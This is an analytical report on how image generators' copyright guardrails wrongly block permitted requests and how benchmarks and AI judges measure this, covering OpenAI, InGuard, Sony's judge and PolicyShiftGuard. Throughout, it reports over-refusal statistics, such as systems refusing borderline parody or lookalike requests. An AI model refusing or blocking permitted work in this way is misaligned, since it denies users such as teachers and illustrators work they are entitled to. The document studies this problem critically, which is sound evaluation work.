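OVERT contains only prompts that at least one model had tended to refuse, so its refusal rates are much higher than an ordinary user would experience. OpenAI's 2025 figures for GPT-4o image generation show how large this difference can be. In the tests of the chat model's refusals described earlier, OpenAI also scored how often the system avoided refusing permitted requests, with 1 as a perfect score.

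| Prompts | Safe: later checks only | Safe: with chat refusals | Not over-refusing: later checks only | Not over-refusing: with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Generated automatically to probe the rules | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Based on realistic use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

The chat model's refusals raised the over-refusal rate from 5.9% to 14.4% on the testers' prompts, but only from 0.4% to 0.7% on realistic prompts. The system was the same in both tests. The testers were looking for ways around the rules, so even their permitted requests tended to be close to something forbidden.

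A simple model connects the two results. Let $b$ be the share of permitted requests that are borderline, $r_b$ the rate at which the system refuses those, and $r_p$ the rate at which it refuses plainly harmless ones. The overall rate of over-refusal is

$$R=b\,r_b+(1-b)\,r_p$$

If the system never refuses plainly harmless requests and refuses borderline ones as often as it refused the testers' permitted requests, the overall rate of 0.7% implies that about 5% of realistic requests are borderline (0.7/14.4). Excluding chat refusals, the estimate is about 7% (0.4/5.9). These assumptions are crude, but the two estimates agree fairly well.

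The average can therefore greatly understate how often a small group of users is refused. Someone who asks for pictures of sunsets will almost never be refused. A cartoonist who parodies films all day makes mostly borderline requests, so her refusal rate is probably closer to the testers' 14.4% than to 0.7%.

Even that comparison is loose, because the scores combine all of OpenAI's policy areas. When OpenAI added the chat refusals, the score for not over-refusing fell from 0.917 to 0.795 on the testers' prompts about violent, abusive or hateful imagery, and from 0.912 to 0.884 on those about erotic content. The document gives separate scores for some policy areas but none for characters, artists or public figures, although it introduced the refusal for living artists' styles. A score for artists would also depend on whether the grader applied OpenAI's rule or copyright law.

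### A test with lookalikes

*InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), from a group at Alibaba, came closer to testing the boundary. It describes a guardrail that works inside the image model and a set of 10,000 prompts for testing it. The prompts cover pornography, gore and five "controlled" characters: Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob.

The harmless prompts include three kinds that a character filter might mistake for controlled ones. The first kind names famous characters who aren't on the controlled list, such as the manga pirate Luffy. The second names companions of controlled characters, such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star. The third describes lookalikes, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles the robot cat Doraemon. Luffy is protected by copyright just as Doraemon is, so the test measures compliance with a company's list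 rather than with copyright law.

InGuard first runs a small classifier on the numbers that the model's own text encoder produces for the prompt, so it doesn't need a separate language model. If the prompt seems to involve a controlled character, InGuard removes the part of the encoded prompt that points towards that character's name, and the model generates the image from what remains instead of refusing the prompt. About halfway through generation, a second classifier checks an estimate of the finished image, and InGuard stops the process if the character is still there.

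The team compared this with the usual setup, which uses one classifier for the prompt and another for the finished picture. For the prompt check, they tried two standard language models, mE5 and mBERT, and used mE5 in the full system. The ranges cover five image models.

| | InGuard | Conventional checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts that the prompt check flagged | 3.8–6.6% | 8.0% (mE5), 13.1% (mBERT) |
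| Harmless requests that the whole system blocked or altered | 2.6–4.5% | 9.3–10.6% |
| All requests that ended safely, counting blocks as safe | 97.9–98.8% | 97.0–98.8% |

InGuard interfered with far fewer harmless requests than the conventional system did, at about the same level of safety. Part of this advantage comes from the settings, because the conventional system blocked prompts at a lower level of suspected pornography or gore in most of the comparisons. The team says it compared complete systems and did not match their thresholds.

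All these rates combine pornography, gore and characters. *InGuard* gives no false alarm rate for characters alone, but its other figures imply a rough upper limit. Across the five image models, the prompt classifier assigned the wrong character label to between 1.2% and 1.9% of all prompts, or at most 185 of the 10,000. Even if every error had been a false alarm on one of the about 7,500 prompts that involved no controlled character, the rate would be only 2.5%. But the errors could be concentrated among the lookalikes, which matter most here. The paper doesn't report how many lookalikes there were, but if there were 150, the classifier could have got every one wrong and still achieved its overall accuracy.

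The measured rate of blocked permitted requests depends heavily on how the test labels prompts, as Snow White shows. The Brothers Grimm published her story in 1812, and Disney released its film version in 1937. The test labels a prompt that names her as controlled, so it counts a filter as successful when it blocks a teacher's request for an illustration of the Grimms' tale. Without a guardrail, the five image models drew the controlled version of Snow White in 37% to 66% of attempts, which means many of the pictures would have been acceptable anyway.

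Among all requests for which the unguarded model drew an acceptable picture, InGuard's prompt check flagged between 35% and 47%, and mE5 flagged about the same share. Most of the flagged prompts did ask for something forbidden, but the model failed to draw it. The false alarm rate is therefore around 5% if the rule covers what users ask for, and around 40% if it covers what they receive.

Test set results also understate the share of a filter's flags that would be wrong in a real service. A quarter of the prompts in this test name a controlled character. Suppose only 2% of real requests do, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 requests, it would flag 198 correctly and 490 wrongly, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong.

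### Who bears the cost?

A wrong refusal mainly harms the user. Higgsfield usually refunds the credits for a blocked picture, but the customer still loses the time spent rewording the request. The harm is greatest for people with an unusual but legitimate need, such as a teacher who wants the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse or an illustrator whose own character resembles a famous one. The illustrator usually has only a help page, while a large studio can negotiate an exception with the provider.

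Companies may also lose frustrated users, and some character owners may object to strict filters. Futurism's *Sora Losers* quotes Altman's claim that some owners had worried OpenAI wouldn't show their characters enough. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a small studio that wants publicity.

Wrongly blocked requests are measured less than protected characters that get through, largely because they are less likely to lead to a lawsuit. If a generator produces Mickey Mouse, Disney can use the picture as evidence in court and demand damages. A user who is refused an original cartoon mouse has no picture to show anyone, and generally has no legal right to one. A company's lawyers will therefore ask how often protected characters get through long before they ask how often permitted requests are blocked.

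OpenAI's reporting has also moved away from measuring over-refusal. The 2025 document gave an over-refusal score beside every safety score. The main safety tests for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 gave no such score because they used only prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card describes the change as a shift towards measuring "real harmful-output risk".

Over-blocking is also harder to measure. Testers have to agree on which requests are permitted, and even judges disagree about parody. Testers must also notice when the system alters a request instead of refusing it. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to reword the harmless prompts in their illegal-activities category, such as scenes from crime games. ChatGPT's refusal rate fell from 74% to 3%, but people judged that only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

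## How can a boundary with no agreed position be measured?

An error rate for a guardrail depends on somebody, or some program, deciding which pictures show a protected entity. Suppose people look at 100 pictures of plumbers and agree that 40 of them show Mario. An automated judge, usually a vision-language model, then answers the same question about each picture. These numbers are invented:

| | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no | Total |
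|---|---|---|---|
| People see Mario | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| People don't see Mario | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of Mario pictures that the judge finds, here 36 of 40, or 90%. *Precision* is the share of its yes answers that are right, 36 of 54, or 67%. The *false positive rate* is the share of pictures without Mario that it flags anyway, 18 of 60, or 30%. Accuracy counts every correct answer, yes or no, and comes to 78%. Many papers also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. With $TP$ for correct yes answers, $FP$ for wrong ones and $FN$ for missed Marios, it is

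$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}=\frac{72}{72+18+4}\approx 77\%$$

Precision would be much lower if Mario were rarer, just as most of a filter's flags can be wrong when few requests are forbidden.

Viewers may disagree about whether a picture shows Mario, although the table presents their verdict as a fact. The judge may also be wrong about what most viewers see. The rule varies too, since a stock-photo agency may have to reject a picture that a fan-art site would accept. Asking more viewers measures the disagreement, and comparing the judge's answers with theirs reveals its errors, but neither determines which rule applies.

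### Sony AI's judge

Hoag and colleagues tested fourteen vision-language models before choosing a judge for their benchmark. They gave each model 14,809 images, some from the web and some generated by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. People had checked every image for a target entity, such as Wonder Woman, and found it in 6,885 of them. The best judge, a version of Qwen3-VL, had an accuracy of 67.7% and an F1 score of 71.3%.

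Those two figures are enough to reconstruct the whole table. The number of errors is

$$E=(1-0.677)\times 14{,}809\approx 4{,}783$$

and since $E$ is $FP+FN$, the definition of F1 gives

$$TP=\frac{F_1\,E}{2(1-F_1)}=\frac{0.713\times 4{,}783}{2\times 0.287}\approx 5{,}942$$

The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 5,942 | 943 | 6,885 |
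| Target absent | 3,840 | 4,084 | 7,924 |

Recall is therefore about 86%, precision about 61% and the false positive rate about 48%. Rounding in the published figures could shift these values by roughly half a percentage point. The values are consistent with the researchers' description of the Qwen3-VL models as having high recall but moderate precision.

The F1 score makes the judge look better than it is. A program that answered "yes" to every image would score 63% on this set, only eight points below the judge, because F1 ignores correct "no" answers.

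However, some of the 3,840 false positives were probably correct answers to the question the judge was given. The labels record whether the *target* is in the image, but the judge was instructed to check for *any* character, celebrity or logo. If an image collected for Zatanna shows Wonder Woman instead, the label is no, and a yes from the judge is scored as an error. The judge also had to name what it saw, so the researchers could have counted a yes only when the name matched the target. When the target appeared alone and the judge answered yes, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time.

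Only 123 of the 201 entities have positive images, because the researchers dropped the positives for any entity that had fewer than ten. So nobody knows how often the judge recognises the other 78. These are probably the more obscure entities, which Stable Diffusion couldn't draw and a web search seldom found.

### A correction that gives a negative number

If a judge's error rates are known, a simple formula can correct for them. Two epidemiologists, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $\theta$ be the true share of pictures with an entity, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. The judge will answer yes for a share $p$ of the pictures:

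$$p=r\theta+f(1-\theta)\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that grade other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing the corrected figure with a confidence interval.

Take an image generator that refuses nothing and has an occurrence rate of 40%, which is typical of the Sony benchmark. With the error rates above,

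$$\theta=\frac{0.40-0.485}{0.863-0.485}\approx -22\%$$

A share of pictures cannot be negative. A judge with a 48% false-positive rate would flag 48% of the pictures even if none contained an entity, but this judge flagged only 40%. All three downloadable models in the benchmark, with rates of 34% to 44%, also get negative shares.

The judge must therefore make far fewer false positives on the benchmark's pictures than on the images used to test it. The results for celebrities confirm this. FLUX.1-dev refused nothing, and the judge found an entity in only 1% to 4% of the pictures that model drew from unnamed descriptions of celebrities, so the false positive rate on those pictures can't be much above 4%. A description such as "tall and lean, with a rugged edge" mostly produces strangers. The test images were harder to judge because each came from a search or a prompt that named an entity,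 so even the failures often resembled somebody famous.

Some researchers replace an impossible result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a program that detects similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. The program's false positive rate was 3%, so the largest share this could turn into zero is just below 3%. For Sony's judge, the same practice would turn 40% into zero and hide the evidence that the error rates were wrong.

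Even when the error rates are right, the correction magnifies chance variation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance grows with $1/(r-f)^2$. Here $r-f$ is 0.38, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 2.6-point error in the corrected rate.

A better method is to have people label a random sample of the benchmark's own pictures, which Hoag and colleagues did not do. Suppose the judge answers yes for 40% of a system's pictures. People look at 200 of the yes pictures and confirm 85% of them, then look at 200 of the no pictures and find an entity in 10%. The corrected share is

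$$0.40\times0.85+0.60\times0.10=40\%$$

with a margin of about three points either way. The correction happens to change nothing in this invented case, but a reader would now have a reason to believe the figure, and the calculation can never go below zero. Doing this for all fourteen systems would take 5,600 labels, well under half the number that people supplied for the original test.

The ranking of the systems is more trustworthy than the rates. If the judge made errors at the same rates on every system's pictures, correcting them would widen the differences between systems but leave their order unchanged. The judge's error rates probably vary somewhat between systems, because some produce mostly logos and others mostly superheroes. *Bias and Uncertainty* distinguishes between calibrating a judge once for all models and calibrating it separately for each. Only a separate calibration sample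 for each system would show whether two systems with similar rates are in the right order.

### Judges that answer yes too often

Models already tended to see protected characters everywhere before Sony's benchmark. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 200 images each for Iron Man, Batman, Spider-Man, Superman and Mario. They made the difficult negatives by describing a character while using his name as a negative prompt, which often produces a lookalike, such as a caped man who resembles Superman.

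Recall was close to 100% for most models, but precision was mostly between 40% and 70%. Claude 3.5 shows how little those numbers can mean. Without any labelled examples to learn from, it had a recall of 100% for all five characters and these precisions:

| | Spider-Man | Batman | Iron Man | Superman | Mario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5's precision | 42% | 51% | 43% | 55% | 64% |
| Published ratio of positive images | 41% | 51% | 44% | 53% | 64% |

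If the ratio is the share of images that show the character, Claude did no better than a program that always answers yes. The paper describes the ratio less clearly, as the proportion "between" positives and negatives. If it is the share, a few other results, including 37% for GPT-4o on Batman, are also lower than an always-yes program could score, so the published tables probably contain an error. Labelled examples helped most models. GPT-4o mini had the best result for Mario, with 82% precision and 93% recall.

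When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to explain its false positives, it listed a hat, moustache, overalls and gloves for Mario, and a cape, a mask and dark colours for Batman. Judge Learned Hand complained about a very similar list in 1930 because the same words fitted two different characters. The explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but they are consistent with a model that counts matching features without checking whether the whole figure is the same.

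Another kind of judge compares a picture with a particular original. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) imitates a test that American courts developed for software. One model describes features of both pictures, such as composition, colour and theme. Another removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as common patterns and generic ideas. Three copies of GPT-4o then score the similarity of what remains from 0 to 1. They exchange reasons and revise their scores for up to five rounds, and a final model gives the verdict.

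*CopyJudge* correctly classified 55 of 60 pictures of cartoon characters and 56 of 60 pictures based on artworks as infringing or not. But Liu and colleagues hand-picked one infringing and one non-infringing picture for each work and generator, which probably excluded the doubtful cases. They also set the score threshold for infringement to maximize F1, apparently on the same pictures.

In their larger test, Liu and colleagues used 4,000 pairs of pictures that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and counted a rating of 4 or more as infringement. *CopyJudge* was 75.7% accurate, but a program that never found infringement would have scored about 73%, because only about 27% of the pairs seem to have been positive, judging by the older measures that flagged nearly everything. The same arithmetic as for Sony's judge gives *CopyJudge* a recall of roughly 47% and a precision of 55%. Its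 near-perfect results therefore depend on easy pictures, and it also needs to be told which original to compare.

### When viewers disagree

Even better judges would have to be checked against someone's judgment. Xu and colleagues chose 50 images that looked hard to classify, asked ten people whether each one resembled the target character, and used the majority's answer as the label. An image was labeled "Batman" whether nine of the ten people saw Batman in it or only six did, so the labels don't show how much people disagreed.

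Those pictures differ a great deal. If a share $q$ of viewers sees Batman, two viewers chosen at random give the same answer with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

which is 82% when $q$ is 0.9 but only 52% when it is 0.6. On the six-to-four picture, even a judge that always matched the majority would contradict 40% of viewers. Ten people are also too few to locate the majority. Six votes out of ten are compatible with anything from about 31% to 83% of the wider public seeing Batman, so a second panel could easily reverse the label.

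Researchers can record how many people voted each way on a picture instead of reducing the votes to a single yes or no. They can then report a judge's errors on pictures that divide people separately from errors on pictures where nearly everyone agrees, because only the second kind is clearly the judge's fault.

The choice of viewers also matters. Xu and colleagues accepted only people who knew all five characters. That makes sense for Batman, but British parents and American engineers will give very different answers about the Gruffalo, so a company rule that covers it has to specify whose recognition counts. The wording of the question matters too. Hoag and colleagues left the target's name out of their judge's instructions to avoid biasing the judge, and a name could also lead people to see a resemblance they wouldn't otherwise have noticed.

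### Adding one feature at a time

If viewers disagree, a tester can measure how their answers change as a picture gets closer to the character. For example, the tester can start with a plumber in grey work clothes and add Mario's features one by one. The tester shows each version to a different group of a few hundred people and asks, "Does this remind you of an existing character? If so, which?" The tester then measures how often the system blocks each version, using many drawings of it in different poses. A company can run the drawings through its output check. An outsider can upload them, ask for a harmless edit such as a new background, and count the refusals.

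The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Features added so far | Viewers who name Mario | Drawings the system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Moustache | 5% | 0% |
| + blue overalls | 12% | 5% |
| + red shirt | 27% | 50% |
| + white gloves | 50% | 95% |
| + red cap | 73% | 100% |
| + short, round build | 88% | 100% |
| + "M" on the cap | 95% | 100% |

Both columns follow an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. For $k$ features,

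$$P(k)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(k-m)}}$$

The midpoint $m$ is the number of features at which the curve reaches 50%, and $s$ sets how steeply it rises there. For the viewers, $m=4$ and $s=1$, and for the system, $m=3$ and $s=3$.

If the rule is to block whatever half of viewers recognise, the difference in midpoints shows that the system blocks one feature too early. If the rule is to block only what at least 80% recognise, the boundary should fall between five and six features, and the system is more than two features too strict. A system with a midpoint of six would be too lenient under the 50% rule. A filter that checks only for names would never block these drawings, so its curve would be flat.

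The slopes measure how sharply judgments change as features are added. Viewers need about 2.2 extra features to go from 25% to 75% recognition, so reasonable people disagree over a wide range. The system crosses the same range in about 0.7 of a feature. That steepness is acceptable because a guardrail has to either block a picture or let it through, and users can learn to work with a predictable limit. A shallow curve for the system would be worse, because two nearly identical plumbers would often get different treatment.

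Some features identify Mario more strongly than others. The "M" probably reveals more than the gloves do, so the tester should add features in several orders and estimate each one's effect. White gloves may also make some people think of Mickey Mouse, so the question shouldn't mention Mario. A control series with the same number of irrelevant details, such as a green scarf and yellow boots, would show whether the system reacts to Mario or just to elaborate costumes. The tester can also run an automated judge on the same drawings and see where its answers differ from the viewers'.

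Nobody appears to have published both curves for the same system. He et al. came closest to a graded test of generators. They increased the number of keywords in a prompt, counted the characters that appeared, and found that 20 well-chosen keywords produced more characters than a 60-word description. But a vision-language model identified the characters, and the test included no guardrail. Sony's benchmark includes a very crude graded test of guardrails, with descriptions of two lengths. Amazon's Titan refused 29% of the 30-word descriptions and 42% of the 60-word ones, whereas the average refusal rate across all systems barely changed. These two points can't locate a midpoint, because a longer description may contain more identifying features or just more adjectives.

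A graded test could also check lookalikes that researchers have labelled by assumption. One of the permitted prompts in *InGuard* describes a round blue robot animal without ears. Doraemon has no ears either, so viewers might well identify the resulting character as him.

### One picture under several rules

When the rules vary, the same picture should get different verdicts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a benchmark for this and a model trained to pass it. The benchmark has 265 images and 28 rules in seven areas, including nudity, privacy and intellectual property. Each image is paired with about eight different combinations of rules, which makes 2,000 cases in all. Of the 265 images, 262 are allowed under some combinations and blocked under others.

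Three vision-language models first recorded simple facts about each image, such as whether it contained a character, a logo or a celebrity's face. A short program then applied the written rules to the majority's answers. This gives the following verdicts under the three rules for intellectual property:

| Picture | Parody-friendly art tool | Stock-photo agency | Brand protection |
|---|---|---|---|
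| Fan drawing of Mario | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Caricature of a film star | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Trainer with a genuine Nike logo | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sketch for an original product | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Counterfeit "Abibas" shoe | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Song and colleagues score a model on every pair of cases that share an image and an area but have different correct verdicts. The model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. If one rule allows an image and two block it, there are two pairs. A model that correctly allows the image under the first rule but blocks it under only one of the others gets one pair right and scores 50% for that image. The Policy Shift Score is the average over all groups of cases that share an image and an area. A model that ignores the rule gives the same answer to both cases in every pair,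 so it scores zero even though half its answers may be correct.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its verdict correctly when the rule changed, which is why the pairs are needed. Song and colleagues built PolicyShiftGuard-7B by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,908 pairs, each combining one image with a rule that allowed it and a rule that blocked it. They penalised the model unless it rated the blocked case as clearly worse. Without that penalty, extra training on the same pairs left its F1 at 59.2.

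People who saw the rules but not the official answers agreed with those answers 89% of the time. That figure is a rough upper limit on agreement, and it shows that writing the rules down doesn't remove all the disagreement. The three models that supplied the facts were unanimous in 97.5% of their decisions, but similar models can make the same mistakes, such as identifying characters who aren't there.

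The results provide very little evidence about characters. The benchmark has one part with rules from the model's training and another with new rules. The only intellectual property rule in the first part is the stock-photo rule, with 37 cases. A small model that hardly ever found violations scored 100% on those cases and one that flagged almost everything scored zero, so all 37 were probably allowed. The second part uses the parody-friendly and brand-protection rules, both of which allow characters and celebrities. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was 80.5% accurate on that part, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5.4, but the two rules differ only on logos and product sketches. Nobody has yet tested whether PolicyShiftGuard-7B would allow a drawing of Mario for the art tool and block the same drawing for the agency.

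PolicyShiftGuard-7B also performs poorly on an unusual rule. The new privacy rule, for a bank's identity checks, blocks every picture *except* identity documents and bank cards. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in 15% of the privacy cases in that part, and Gemini in 92%. The small model, which answers in about a sixth of a second, might work well for a company with a simple list of exceptions, but a rule that reverses the usual logic needs separate testing.

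### What a test should report

Most of the faults described here would have been visible, or cheap to fix, if the researchers had published a little more. A test of how well a system separates protected entities from generic styles should report at least the following:

- The rule, word for word, including whether it covers what the user asks for or what the picture shows, and whose recognition counts.
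- How many requests the rule forbids, how many it allows, and how many of the allowed ones are close to the boundary.
- How many requests ended in a refusal, an altered picture or an ordinary one, and how several pictures from one request count. Hoag and colleagues drew two pictures per prompt, although their formula assumes at most one. If each picture has a 40% chance of showing an entity, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does is 64%.
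- The exact question put to the automated judge, and people's answers to that same question for a random sample of the test's own pictures from each system. About 200 yes verdicts and 200 no verdicts per system would usually be enough.
- All four counts of right and wrong verdicts, next to the scores of a program that always answers yes and one that always answers no.
- The number of people who looked at each picture, how the researchers recruited them, and how their votes split.
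- The uncorrected rate, the corrected rate and a margin of error. If the correction gives an impossible number, the researchers should publish it and look for the cause.
- For companies, people's verdicts on a sample of the pictures that the output check withheld. Outsiders never see those pictures, so only the company can find out how many of them were original plumbers.
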